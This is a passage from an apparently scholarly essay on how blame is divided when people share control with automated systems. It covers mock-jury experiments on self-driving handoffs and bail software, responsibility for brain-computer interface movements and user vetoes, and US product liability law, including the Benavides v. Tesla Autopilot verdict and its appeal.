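Beckers and colleagues regard this as a mismatch between blame and ability, because it violates the rule that responsibility should not exceed ability. But they asked how "responsible" each party was, and deliberately didn't specify whether they meant legal, causal, moral or role responsibility. A reader who gave Robyn 90 might have meant only that watching the road was Robyn's job. Readers also gave similar reasons in both distraction conditions, so they may have paid little attention to whether the distraction was a choice.

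In *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, Avery asked Americans eligible for jury service whom they blamed for crashes after similar handoffs. One group of 30 read sixteen accident reports in which a car's software had told the driver to take over. The reports varied in how much recent practice the driver had, how difficult the situation was and how long after the handoff the crash happened. On a scale from 0, "definitely the human driver", to 100, "definitely the AI", the average answer was 12.5. The average was also 12.5 in a second group of 30, who chose between the driver and the software's developers, and 15.4 in a third group of 30, who chose between the driver and the company.

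Readers leaned towards blaming the driver even when the crash came within moments of the handoff. As one would expect, they also blamed the driver in reports where the driver had been in control for half an hour or more before crashing. A drawback of the scale is that it makes readers divide the fault between the driver and the company. Someone who thought the driver very careless and the company nearly as careless would have to give the same answer, a little below 50, as someone who thought neither had done much wrong.

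Avery tested whether people always blame whoever had control last, using 130 people and a different case, in which a judge follows a recommendation and sets bail too high, possibly because of racial bias. When the recommendation came from software, the average answer was 37.6, on the judge's side of the midpoint. When it came from a human expert, the average was 46.8, not reliably different from an even split. People therefore seem to excuse software for a bad recommendation more readily than they excuse a human expert.

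Avery suggests that people find less fault with machines because they do not see them as moral agents. Readers rated the software's moral capacity at 18 out of 100, compared with 50 for the expert and 63 for the judge, and they tended to find more fault with parties they rated higher. That would explain why they found less fault with the software, but not why they also found so little with the car company in the driving stories. Avery guesses that readers either group the company with its machine or think of a company much as they think of a machine.

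### Control matters, up to a point

People take some account of control when they assign blame. Yamazoe and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions*, report that Zhai, Wang and Liu's *Human and machine drivers* (2023) found people held the human less responsible as the level of automation rose, partly because they thought the human had less control. McManus, Mesick and Rutchick, in *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm*, similarly found that people shifted blame to others when a driver or soldier was less involved in the harm, or did not know about the programming that led to it.

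These results are compatible with the story about Robyn if people notice whether a driver has a steering wheel but not whether the driver can use it in time. In terms of the earlier rule, they would be noticing authority more than ability. If so, a manufacturer could keep blame on the driver by fitting an override that hardly anyone can use fast enough.

People also blame the occupants of cars that have no steering wheel. In *Not in Control, but Liable?* (2024), Zhai, Wang and Liu compared people riding in driverless cars with passengers in ordinary taxis. Participants in China and South Korea held the driverless cars' occupants more responsible, although neither group could control the vehicle. Participants expected these occupants to foresee what might happen when they used a driverless car, but did not think they had more control than taxi passengers.

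That expectation is somewhat reasonable for an owner, who chose the car and could have read about its faults. It is much less reasonable for someone who hails a driverless taxi, because that passenger knows no more about the software than an ordinary passenger knows about a taxi driver's eyesight. Readers still held both the owner and the driverless taxi passenger more responsible than a conventional taxi passenger.

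### Nurses and ambulance crews

Many organisations put a person "in the loop", where they must approve each decision, or "on the loop", where they intervene only when necessary. *In the loop, out of sync* (2026) reports two experiments, with 780 people in total, on whether observers care about the difference. In the stories, software called Astra wrongly gives a hospital patient low priority, and the patient dies. Readers rated the software, the nurse who operated it, the hospital's IT staff who designed it and the board that commissioned it.

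In the first experiment, readers gave almost the same ratings whether the nurse was in the loop or on the loop. Ratings of the nurse, IT staff and board changed only when the software ran without human oversight, and those of the nurse changed most. As with Douer and Meyer's two weapons, the difference between being in the loop and on the loop matters when a busy nurse does not check every case, and readers did not take this into account.

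The second experiment also varied whether the software met the tracking and tracing conditions for meaningful human control. When it did not, readers blamed the IT staff and the board more, but they did not blame the nurse any less. The effects were small, accounting for about 2 per cent of the variation in ratings of the IT staff and 3 per cent for the board. Still, they show that people can blame a designer more without blaming the operator less, although Meier and colleagues found a trade-off between the two in one of their studies.

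All of these readers were judging somebody else. Yamazoe and Yamaguchi instead asked 34 staff at a fire station in Himeji, Japan, about crashes of autonomous ambulances they might one day work in. They told the staff to imagine automation so advanced that the crew would not have to touch the wheel or pedals. Even so, 21 of the 34 (62 per cent) said the crew on board would be most responsible for a crash in normal driving. Eight chose the driving system or its manufacturer, and five chose the fire department.

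Emergency driving made the staff more anxious and less willing to ride in the ambulance, but 30 of them named the same party as responsible as before. Those who named the crew both times gave it about 85 per cent of the responsibility on average. One person refused to use automated driving at all if drivers might have to answer for its crashes.

The staff were mostly blaming themselves and their colleagues, so their answers do not look like a bias against other people. They may reflect a professional view that whoever takes an ambulance onto the road is responsible for it. But the sample came from a single station, and the questionnaire did not describe a particular crash or specify whether the crew had a chance to prevent it. Some staff may have assumed that the crew were meant to supervise the automation.

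### From stories to juries

Awad and Avery both want to forecast what juries will do. In actual trials, Tesla won two cases over its driver assistance in 2023 (Carrier Management, 2023), but a Florida jury in 2025 put part of the blame for a fatal crash on the company (Axios, *Tesla Autopilot verdict sends a chill across the industry*, 2025).

Participants in these experiments spend a few minutes alone with a paragraph that tells them the driver failed to act, so their ratings are closer to a juror's first impression than to a verdict. A jury has to decide what happened before it can decide who was at fault. A company's lawyers may argue that the driver ignored warnings, while the victim's lawyers may produce emails showing that engineers knew of a fault. Jurors also hear experts, see the injured person or the family, and argue with one another before they vote.

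Courts also ask jurors to distinguish between questions such as who caused a crash and who is legally liable for it. Avery asked 35 people about fault, cause, blame and legal liability and found no significant difference between their answers to the four questions. Ordinary people may not distinguish between these ideas, but 35 people, each reading about one accident, are too few to rule out differences. A Korean experiment, *Understanding Attitudes toward Autonomous Vehicle in Tort Liability* (2025), tested whether wording matters by having 6,200 people act as mock judges, some given legal terms and others everyday words.

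### Mistake or moral judgment?

If readers blame Robyn because they wrongly think any alert driver could have taken over in time, better information should change their ratings. Avery tested this on 80 people using the bail story. Half of them also read about research on why people perform badly after a machine hands over control. Their average answer was 49.4, almost exactly an even split, compared with 38.3 for the rest. The information was one-sided and explicit that handoffs set people up to fail, so some readers may just have given the answer it implied. Still, the result suggests that people blame operators partly because they don't know how hard the job is.

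Even the informed readers gave the judge about half the fault, perhaps with good reason, since the story said that the judge was ultimately responsible and had to review every case. Robyn likewise agreed to supervise the car, and many of the readers mentioned this in explaining their ratings. On this view, Robyn is to blame for neglecting an accepted duty, whether or not a last-second rescue was possible.

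If people reason this way, they should put more of the blame on the manufacturer when it tells drivers that they don't need to watch. In *What would I see in court?*, Stewart and Gallegos (2025) gave 403 Americans four stories about self-driving cars that misread road signs, then asked how their opinions would change if the manufacturer had advertised that drivers could do other things at the wheel. In three of the stories, more than half said they would blame the manufacturer more. The question was leading, but the answer makes sense, because a driver who believed the advertisement did not knowingly accept a duty to watch.

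The duty to pay attention is a good reason to blame a driver who chose to look away, but a poor one to blame a driver whose attention lapsed after hours of uneventful supervision. People cannot reliably stay attentive under those conditions, so not every lapse is a fault, even if the driver promised to pay attention. Such a driver may still be to blame for accepting the job, but only if they knew, or should have known, how hard it was. Manufacturers are much more likely to know this than drivers.

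The duty also does not explain why the manufacturer receives so little blame. If blame does not have to add up to a fixed total, as Kiener argues, Robyn can deserve a great deal of it and the company that designed the handoff can deserve just as much. The manufacturer's low blame rating is therefore a clearer sign of error in these experiments than the driver's high one.

The ratings record whom readers blame, but they cannot prove who deserves blame, because all of the readers could be wrong. Experiments can show that people treat cases that seem alike differently, or that they change their minds when they learn a fact. Deciding whether two cases are alike takes a moral argument. For example, a human and a machine that make the same mistake differ in at least one way that matters, since only the human could have felt bound by a duty to watch the road.

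## Responsibility for movements made through a brain-computer interface

When a paralysed person moves a robotic arm through a brain-computer interface, a computer estimates the intended movement from signals in the brain. If the arm hits someone, nobody can check that estimate against anything the person's body did, whereas a driver's hands show which way the driver meant to steer.

### From brain signal to movement

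Electrodes on the scalp record the average activity of large numbers of neurons, while electrodes inside the brain can record single neurons. A program called a decoder then estimates what the user is trying to do, such as move a cursor up, by looking for patterns that go with that intention. Users often produce these patterns by imagining the movement.

The estimate is imperfect, so a second algorithm may modify it before the device acts. It might smooth out jerks, complete a half-recognised word or guide a robotic hand towards the nearest cup. The user then sees or hears the result and adjusts.

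*Use of Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces in Pediatric Neurosurgery* (Bergeron, Iorio-Morin et al., 2023) describes many weeks of training in which the user practises and engineers tune the decoder. The tuning doesn't last, because the electrodes shift by fractions of a millimetre and the same intention can produce different signals the next day. At the time, specialists had to supervise the recalibration constantly, though researchers were trying to automate it.

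In the blending formula, the wheelchair user's input h was the position of a joystick, which anyone could measure. With a brain-computer interface, h is the output of an algorithm and may be wrong before the assisting software changes anything.

### An arm hits someone

Suppose Anna is paralysed and uses a brain implant to control a robotic arm on her wheelchair. There is a cup on her right, and her carer, Ben, is leaning in on her left. The arm swings left and breaks Ben's nose. There are at least four possible explanations:

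| Explanation | What Anna intended | Decoder's estimate | Command to the arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding error | Reach right | Left | Left |
| Passing thought | Nothing yet | Left | Left |
| Overcorrection by the assisting software | Reach right | Right | Left |
| Intended blow | Hit Ben | Left | Left |

If the device stored its estimates and commands, investigators could spot the overcorrection quickly, because only in that case do the two differ. The assisting software may have wrongly predicted that Anna wanted the phone on her left.

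A decoding error takes more work to find. Investigators would need to compare the original brain recording with recordings from sessions in which engineers asked Anna to reach left or right. If the recording resembles her usual pattern for "right", the decoder misread it. But the comparison is less reliable if the electrodes have moved since those sessions, which is one of the more likely causes of a decoding error.

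It is hard to tell a passing thought from an intended movement. *Brain-Computer Interface tool use and the Contemplation Conundrum* (Mehta, 2025) discusses Noland Arbaugh, the first person to receive a Neuralink implant, who played chess on a livestream in 2024 by imagining the cursor moving. A chess player imagines several moves before choosing one. Imagining a pawn on d4 while considering the move activates many of the same brain areas as imagining it there in order to play the move, so a decoder might play a move that the player goes on to reject.

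Mehta argues that no known brain signal separates intending a movement from imagining it. Even the readiness potential, a build-up of activity before people move, looks the same when they only imagine moving. This shows that a stray thought could move the pawn, but not how often it would. Arbaugh says the cursor goes where he wants it to.

The device's records might therefore clear Anna, but they could not prove that she meant to hit Ben. Investigators would need ordinary evidence of her intent, such as a threat, a quarrel or a video of the arm's path.

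How much we can learn from the path depends on the kind of control Anna has. Van Stuijvenberg, Samlal and colleagues (2024), in *The ethical significance of user-control in AI-driven speech-BCIs*, distinguish executory control, which is control over whether the device acts and towards what goal, from "guidance control", which is the ability to keep adjusting the action while it happens. Fischer and Ravizza use the same term for a different kind of control, which requires a mechanism that responds to reasons and is the person's own.

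If Anna steers the arm continuously and it followed Ben's head for two seconds as he ducked, a passing thought is a poor explanation for the blow, unless the assisting software was tracking his head. If she only selects a target and the machine controls the movement, a single brief signal could have produced the whole blow.

Before anyone examines such evidence, the better guess may well be that the blow was an accident. Suppose, using invented figures, that a stray thought causes one movement in 1,000, and that one in 100 of those stray movements hits somebody. Stray thoughts then cause ten blows per million movements. If users deliberately hit someone once per million movements, ten of every eleven blows from these two causes are accidental. A recorded threat would change the odds, but it would be a mistake to assume that Anna meant to hit Ben just because the arm "does what she thinks".

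### Cars, dogs and faulty products

*Ethical aspects of brain computer interfaces* (Burwell, Sample and Racine, 2017) reviews 42 articles and reports that some ethicists hold users responsible for unintended movements. These ethicists compare the user to the driver of a car, the parent of a child or the owner of a dog.

An owner can keep a dog away from visiting children, but if Anna switches off her arm she loses the use of it, perhaps when she needs it most. As with other learning machines, the comparison is a better reason to make her pay for harm the arm causes than to blame her for it.

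Still, the comparison helps identify Anna's duties. If she knew the decoder had been misreading her signals all morning but kept reaching for things while Ben's face was nearby, she would share the blame even though she never meant to hit him.

Other ethicists cited in Burwell and colleagues' review treat unintended movements as product faults and would make the manufacturer pay. This works well for the overcorrection, and for a decoding error that happened because the company had not arranged for recalibration. The passing thought is harder, because the decoder correctly recognised an imagined movement, and the company can say that nobody knows how to separate imagining from intending.

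However, a company that says this admits that it expected stray thoughts to move the arm sometimes. It therefore had a duty to make those movements less dangerous, for example by limiting the arm's speed and force near people.

### What the user meant to do

Philosophers of action start from the user's intention instead. Mehta describes two earlier accounts. Steinert and colleagues point out that people who use these devices always act by doing something else, as you wave to a friend by raising your hand. Anna, for example, moves the arm by imagining it moving. Rainey and colleagues distinguish control over whether and when to act from control over how the action happens. A user may have the first kind of control but little of the second, so some of the device's movements resemble involuntary ones. Rainey and colleagues propose widening the legal idea of a "willed bodily movement" to cover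 actions people perform through such devices.

Mehta uses the philosopher Alfred Mele's two conditions for an intentional action. The intention must accurately represent the movement, and the person must guide the movement as it happens. The stray chess move fails these conditions, and Mehta calls it voluntary but unintentional. The move is clearly unintentional, but it is doubtful that it was voluntary. The player wanted to make some move, but a player who imagined the pawn on d4 and rejected the idea never willed it to go there. The stray move is more like knocking over a piece while reaching across the board.

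If intention is the test, Anna is to blame only for the intended blow. That is too lenient, because people can also be to blame for harm they cause through carelessness. Some writers cited in Burwell and colleagues' review worry that these devices bypass a check that the body normally provides, since you can usually imagine hitting someone without moving your arm. We can't reasonably expect Anna never to have an angry thought, but if she knows that angry thoughts move the arm, we can expect her to switch it off during an argument.

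Fischer and Ravizza's test works better here. Anna's own deliberation did not produce the blow in any of the three accidental cases, and in the case of the passing thought it might have stopped the blow, given the chance. So she lacked guidance control over the movement. But she may have had guidance control over her earlier decision to keep the arm on, and we can trace responsibility back to that decision if she understood the danger.

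After a year of choosing to use the assisting software and learning how it behaves, a user might reasonably regard its corrections as part of how she acts, much as someone who relies on a coin toss accepts the result. She would then bear more responsibility if it made a familiar mistake, but not if an overnight update had changed its behaviour without her knowledge.

Richter (2026), in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, argues that a device can have operational and strategic autonomy but not moral autonomy. On this view, Anna can let the decoder handle the details of a movement without giving up her own moral autonomy. The view also implies that the decoder cannot be morally responsible for Ben's injury, but it does not settle whether responsibility lies with Anna, the engineers or the company.

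### When software completes the sentence

Wolkenstein, Jox and Friedrich (2018), in *Brain–Computer Interfaces*, complained that ethicists had neglected the part algorithms play in these devices. Algorithms play an especially large part in devices that turn attempted speech into text or a synthetic voice. Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues cite one system that produced 62 words a minute from a vocabulary of 125,000, with a word error rate of 23.8 per cent, or about 15 errors a minute.

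Language models fill gaps by predicting likely words. This limits the user's control in one sense, since the user did not choose the predicted words. But removing the model could leave the user with even less control over the message, because current decoders make many more mistakes without one.

People often don't know exactly what they are going to say until they say it, so a user might see a sentence that the software has completed and think, "Yes, I suppose that's what I meant." Accepting the sentence gives the user some responsibility for letting it stand, but does not show that they intended it from the start. Anna has no similar chance to correct a blow after it lands.

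Sources of error are also hard to separate. These devices decode speech from a brain area that is also active when people hear speech, so a device might pick up someone else's words. Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues note that users get no direct feedback about such errors. If a doctor asks a patient whether to continue life-sustaining treatment, a single wrong word could be disastrous. The doctor should ask again in different words and, if possible, confirm the answer by another method, such as eye movements.

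### What researchers, the public and users think

The people who build these devices mostly hold users responsible. Nijboer, Clausen and colleagues (2011), in *The Asilomar Survey*, questioned 145 researchers at a 2010 conference in California, about half of those attending. Of the 144 who answered a question about responsibility, 65 per cent agreed that users are "responsible for the actions they execute" and the messages they send, though only 8 per cent agreed completely. Another 13 per cent disagreed and 21.5 per cent did not know.

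Many researchers commented that their answer would depend on the decoder's accuracy, whether the user knew it was unreliable, whether it was working properly at the time, and the user's competence and mental state. These comments are more informative than the percentages. The question is also ambiguous, because a researcher could agree with it and still deny that a stray movement is an action the user "executed".

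*Thoughts Unlocked by Technology* (Schmid, Friedrich and colleagues, 2021) reports a 2018 survey of 1,000 members of the German public aged 18 to 65. Of these, 76 per cent held the user responsible for actions carried out through an interface, 18 per cent were neutral and 6 per cent disagreed. In the same survey, 69 per cent said that such an action is still a human action.

Only 8 per cent of the German respondents said they had ever tried a brain-computer interface. Before answering, they all watched a two-minute video in which a paralysed person successfully moved a robotic arm. Most people would probably hold Anna responsible for picking up a cup. The survey included no question about an arm that hit someone by mistake.

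Schmid and colleagues write that users tend to deny responsibility for unsuccessful or harmful actions. They give no figure but cite *The Power of Thoughts* (2021), which is based on interviews with 24 healthy people, including gamers, pilots and developers. *Die Kraft der Gedanken* (2019), Schmid's thesis based on 24 such interviews, sorts the interviewees into three groups by how they assigned responsibility.

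A user who disowns a device's failure might be self-serving, but might also be correct, because a device that fails has often done something the user did not intend. Conversely, Burwell and colleagues cite research in which users wrongly claimed to have caused an action themselves. A user's account therefore doesn't settle whether the user or the device caused a movement.

People who depend on the technology may have reasons to accept responsibility. *What is it like to use a BCI?* (Kögel, Jox and Friedrich, 2020) reports interviews with nine medical users, who saw themselves as active operators. The review *Using brain-computer interfaces* describes a study of 15 people with implants that stimulate the brain. The study raised the concern that a future device might weaken their sense of accountability if others blamed the device for what they said or did. Their implants did not move anything,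 but the concern also applies to Anna. If everyone blames the arm for her mistakes, they may stop giving her credit for what she does with it.

Surveys can show what users are willing to take responsibility for and what they need to know before accepting an implant, but not whether Anna meant to hit Ben. A more useful survey would describe all four versions of the accident and ask about each. People who blamed Anna equally for the decoding error and the intended blow would be ignoring a difference that matters on almost any account of blame.

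### Should users have a veto?

One proposal is to let users veto a movement. The device could wait for a confirming signal before acting, or act at once and stop if the user objects.

A veto has to reach the arm in time. If the arm moves at 1 metre per second and Ben's face is 40 centimetres away, it hits him after 0.4 seconds. If Anna needs 0.3 seconds to notice the mistake and the decoder needs another 0.2 to recognise her veto, the veto arrives 0.1 seconds too late. At a quarter of the speed, she would have more than a second to spare. So a veto is of little use unless the designer also slows the arm down near people.

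The veto should also use a separate channel where possible. If shifted electrodes cause the decoder to misread "right" as "left", they may cause it to miss "stop" too. A blink or another muscle movement would be safer, but some users cannot move any muscles.

False vetoes are another problem. Suppose Anna's arm makes 1,000 movements a day, ten of them unwanted. A veto that stops eight of the ten but wrongly interrupts 3 per cent of the other 990 will cause about 30 needless stops a day. Anna might understandably turn it off. Some needless stops are dangerous, for example when a wheelchair stops in the middle of a road.

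If the device waits for confirmation before acting, the user doesn't have to rush to stop an unwanted movement before the arm completes it, but every action takes longer. Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues warn that requiring a signal to start speech may conflict with speed and continuity. A short delay matters little when a patient is consenting to surgery, but a lot in a conversation with friends. The device could ask for confirmation only before risky movements or important messages, although someone would have to decide which movements and messages qualify.

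A good veto would also provide some of the evidence missing in Anna's case. If she deliberately confirmed the movement towards Ben, a passing thought is much less likely to have caused it. Not stopping the arm when she had plenty of time would be weaker evidence, because she might have frozen, been looking elsewhere or been too tired. *The Power of Thoughts* found that using these devices left people mentally exhausted.

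A company should not treat a user's failure to veto a movement as consent. If it sold an arm that moves too fast for her to stop, adding a veto does not make her responsible when the arm hits someone. The veto might instead make her a moral crumple zone, blamed for not using a stop signal that she could not have used in time.

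## How courts and statutes divide responsibility

A court hearing an injury claim has to decide who pays, even if the machine's records are incomplete or nobody is clearly to blame. For machines with controllers, courts have mostly relied on rules older than the software.

### Negligence, defects and percentages

To win a negligence claim, an injured person has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused the injury. The court compares the defendant with a reasonable person, so a driver who tries hard but drives badly is still negligent.

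Product liability depends more on the product's condition than on its maker's conduct. American courts recognise three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a flaw in one item, such as a cracked steering rod, that makes it differ from its design. A design defect affects every item built to that design. A product can also be defective because its maker failed to warn of a danger that was not obvious.

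*Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) describes Florida's two tests for a design defect. Under the first, a design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way. Under the second, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and not using that alternative made the product unreasonably dangerous. Under either test, the court must judge the product by what engineers knew when the company made it.

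Comparative fault lets a jury assign each party a percentage of the fault. Suppose a pedestrian loses 1,000,000, and the jury assigns 60 per cent to the driver, 30 per cent to the manufacturer and 10 per cent to the pedestrian, who stepped out without looking. Where each party pays only its own share, as is usual in Florida, the manufacturer owes 300,000. Some legal systems let the pedestrian collect 900,000 from the manufacturer, which then has to recover the driver's share from the driver, so the manufacturer may pay three times as much for the same conduct.

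The percentages are also a poor measure of moral blame, because they have to add up to 100. If the driver had been drunk instead of distracted, the jury would probably have assigned the driver a larger share and the manufacturer a smaller one, even though the design would have been just as bad. On Kiener's view, one party's moral blame does not shrink because another's grows.

### The crash in Key Largo

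The best-documented American case about a driver and a control algorithm is *Benavides v. Tesla*. After dark on 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S home to Key Largo, Florida, on a two-lane country road. He had switched on Autopilot, which steers the car and controls its speed but requires the driver to watch the road at all times.

Autopilot limited the car to 45 miles per hour on such a road. McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 while the software kept steering. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, he was on the phone to an airline, trying to book a flight, when he dropped the phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. The crash killed her and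 severely injured him.

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) says the car's recordings show that it detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but sounded no alarm and never applied its emergency brakes. About a minute before the crash, the car had displayed an alert that cruise control would not brake while McGee was pressing the accelerator. Autopilot shut itself off 1.65 seconds before the impact. The parties disagreed about whether McGee's foot on the accelerator had also disabled the emergency braking.

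McGee told the emergency operator straight away that he hadn't been looking. He later agreed that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, which gives a driver 11 seconds at 62 miles per hour. He knew that the car would not stop for signs or lights and that he had to stop it himself, but he also believed that it would not hit a parked car.

McGee is therefore a poor example of a moral crumple zone. His brakes worked, he had enough time to use them, and he understood his duty. His one serious mistake about the technology was thinking the car would save him if he neglected that duty.

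The evidence against Tesla concerned how it had dealt with drivers like McGee. If a driver kept ignoring reminders to pay attention, Autopilot recorded a "strikeout" and switched off, but the driver could use it again after shifting into park and back into drive. McGee had 23 strikeouts in three months, many of them less than ten minutes apart, and one on the journey that ended in the crash. Tesla recorded this misuse but did not significantly restrict his use of the system. The software that counted his strikeouts could also have been programmed to impose a longer ban, without any employee having to read his records.

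### The claims and the verdict

Angulo and the family of Benavides Leon argued that Autopilot had three design defects. It worked on roads it was not designed for, although the manual said its steering function was only for highways and limited-access roads. It monitored attention mainly by checking whether the driver's hands were on the wheel, not by watching the driver with a camera. Its emergency braking responded only to hazards in the car's own lane. The plaintiffs also argued that Tesla's warnings were inadequate.

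In June 2025 Judge Beth Bloom dismissed their claims of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation but let a jury hear the rest. According to Stempel (2025), she reasoned that McGee's admission of careless driving did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly since he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. She allowed the claim about warnings partly because drivers might struggle to find the risks in a manual on the car's touchscreen.

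The plaintiffs also pointed to a Tesla commercial that described the person in the driver's seat as "only there for legal reasons". There was no evidence that McGee had seen it, though he said he had probably watched videos of people driving Teslas without using their hands. The commercial is therefore better evidence of what Tesla encouraged drivers to believe than of why McGee believed it.

In August 2025 the jury assigned 67 per cent of the responsibility to McGee and 33 per cent to Tesla. It put the plaintiffs' losses at 129 million dollars, so Tesla owed

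0.33 × 129 million = 42.57 million

Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that $19.5 million of this was for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. McGee was not a defendant, because he had already settled with the plaintiffs for an undisclosed sum.

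Tesla's share was about twice the average score that mock jurors gave car companies in Avery's experiment. But the Tesla jury had heard about the 23 strikeouts, while Avery's mock jurors read only short accident reports.

Punitive damages are closer to a judgment of blame than the percentages are, since their purpose is to punish. They depend on how bad Tesla's own conduct was, while the percentages compare Tesla's fault with McGee's. A company can behave very badly and still have the smaller share because the driver behaved even worse. It is therefore consistent for Tesla to have a third of the fault and receive all of the punishment, although Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) objects that the jury held the driver primarily responsible.

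### Tesla's case that the driver alone was at fault

In a motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee was the sole cause of the crash because he was speeding, had overridden the cruise control, and was looking for his phone instead of watching the road. It also argued that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash, and that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers".

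Everyone agrees that McGee was at fault, but others could be too. Tesla must also argue that a better design would have made no difference, and the plaintiffs' own experts gave this some support. They accepted that McGee might have been distracted by his phone in a car without Autopilot, and that blocking Autopilot on that road would not have stopped him from accelerating. Other drivers have run the same stop sign without using Autopilot. But a driver who has to steer has a much stronger reason to keep looking up. Nobody can know for certain what would have happened with a better design, but in a civil case the jury only had to decide what was more likely than not.

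The argument about the technology of 2019 answers the complaint about emergency braking well, but it answers the other two less well. A car can block automated steering on a country road, or lock out a driver after repeated strikeouts, without being able to recognise a parked Tahoe. General Motors had been selling a system since 2017 that worked only on mapped highways and used a camera to check where the driver was looking. One rival product does not make a feature standard in the industry, as Tesla would point out, but it shows that engineers knew how to build it.

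Tesla also warned that such verdicts would discourage safety features. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce adds that Tesla might have limited its liability by offering no driver assistance at all, and that jurors who know about a crash tend to overestimate how obvious the danger was beforehand. The worry about hindsight is reasonable and is one reason to judge a design by the records a company had before the crash. The worry about discouraging safety features is less convincing here. Saving lives is a good reason to sell a car with driver assistance, but it doesn't justify letting a driver reset his 23rd strikeout by moving the gear selector.

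### The appeal

In February 2026, Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, saying that the trial evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla rejected a $60 million settlement offer before the trial.

Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. On 9 July 2026, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting Tesla (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). They want the court to enter judgment for Tesla or order a new trial or, failing that, to remove or at least reduce the punitive damages. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which filed its own brief the same day, lists the appeal as pending.

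Part of the dispute is about arithmetic. Florida limits punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, but the two sides disagree about which figure to multiply. Judge Bloom used the full losses, before the reduction for McGee's share, which gives a limit of

3 × 129 million = 387 million

so the award of 200 million stands. Tesla's supporters use only what Tesla owes:

3 × 42.57 million = 127.71 million

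On their reading, the percentages would affect the punishment as well as the compensation, and the award would have to fall by about 72 million. The Chamber argues that otherwise a company with 1 per cent of the fault for losses of 1 million could owe 10,000 in compensation and 3 million in punishment. That would be strange, but the Chamber's rule is also strange because it lowers the maximum punishment for a dangerous design whenever the company's customer is especially reckless.

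A more basic question is whether Tesla should owe any punitive damages. Florida allows them only with clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence, and in 2025 a state appeal court refused to allow them in *Tesla v. Banner*, another case about a fatal Autopilot crash. The court reasoned that Autopilot met industry standards and that Tesla had repeatedly warned against misusing it. The Eleventh Circuit could therefore accept that Tesla was partly at fault and still cancel most of the damages the jury awarded against the company.

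Electrek reports that in October 2025 the judge penalised Tesla for "willful" violations, after an independent researcher had recovered crash data that the company had told the plaintiffs did not exist. Withholding the data cannot have caused the crash, but it is a failure of answerability, because the family could not learn what the car had detected.

### Cases that Tesla won or settled

In 2023, a jury in Riverside, California, had to decide whether Autopilot or a person had turned the steering wheel, whereas the Florida jury knew roughly what had happened and had to decide what Tesla should have done about it. *Tesla convinces jury its Autopilot wasn't at fault* (Nayak, 2023) describes how Micah Lee's Model 3 veered off a freeway and hit a tree, killing him and seriously injuring two passengers. The passengers sought $400 million and blamed a faulty steering command from Autopilot. Tesla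 replied that Lee had been drinking, that nothing showed Autopilot was on, and that someone in the car must have turned the wheel. The jury sided with Tesla on its fourth day of deliberation. Earlier that year, a Los Angeles jury had rejected a claim that Autopilot steered a woman's car into a median.

These verdicts are consistent with the one in Florida, because a jury that isn't convinced the software moved the wheel has no reason to consider whether the design was reasonable. The Riverside passengers had the same difficulty as anyone trying to establish whether Anna or her decoder moved the robotic arm, although a steering wheel leaves better evidence.

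In 2026, Tesla settled at least two more cases over fatal crashes. Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026) describes the death of Johna Story, 71, who was directing traffic around an earlier accident on an Arizona highway in 2023. Sun glare had blinded drivers, and a Tesla using the company's Full Self-Driving system hit her at high speed. Her daughter sued both Tesla and the driver. Federal regulators have since reviewed similar crashes in which the system failed to detect that its cameras' view was impaired, or alerted the driver too late.

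Tesla reached the other settlement in September, less than two months before the trial was due to start. Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez died in 2023 when his Model S hit a fire truck that was blocking a California highway with its lights flashing. Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Its Autopilot Fire Truck Case* reports that Autopilot had been on for about 12 minutes and that he had generally kept a hand on the wheel. Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026) reports that Tesla argued he had ignored warnings in the manual and the car. The judge had ruled that the name "Autopilot" was "plausibly misleading".

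These drivers may have had better excuses than McGee. If software stops detecting the road and gives an alert too late, a driver who relied on it has less chance to prevent the crash. A trial might have established how much chance each driver had, but both cases were settled and the terms are secret.

### An accelerator press in Texas

A driver's override does not settle who was at fault either. In a 2026 case in Texas, a Model 3 crashed into a family's home and killed a 76-year-old woman. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that investigators found the driver had fully pressed the accelerator, which "overrode" Autopilot.

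McGee had pressed his accelerator no more than a fifth of the way. That raised the car's speed but left the software steering, so he and the software each controlled part of the car's movement. Pressing the accelerator all the way gives the driver much more of that control.

The finding in Texas is strong evidence against the theory that Autopilot accelerated into the house by itself. It does not explain why the driver pressed the pedal. Someone who mistakes the accelerator for the brake is much less culpable than someone who accelerates towards a house on purpose. The finding also does not settle whether a car should obey a fully pressed accelerator when there is a building in front of it. The engineers who gave the pedal priority can be asked to defend that choice.

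### What a few trials can show

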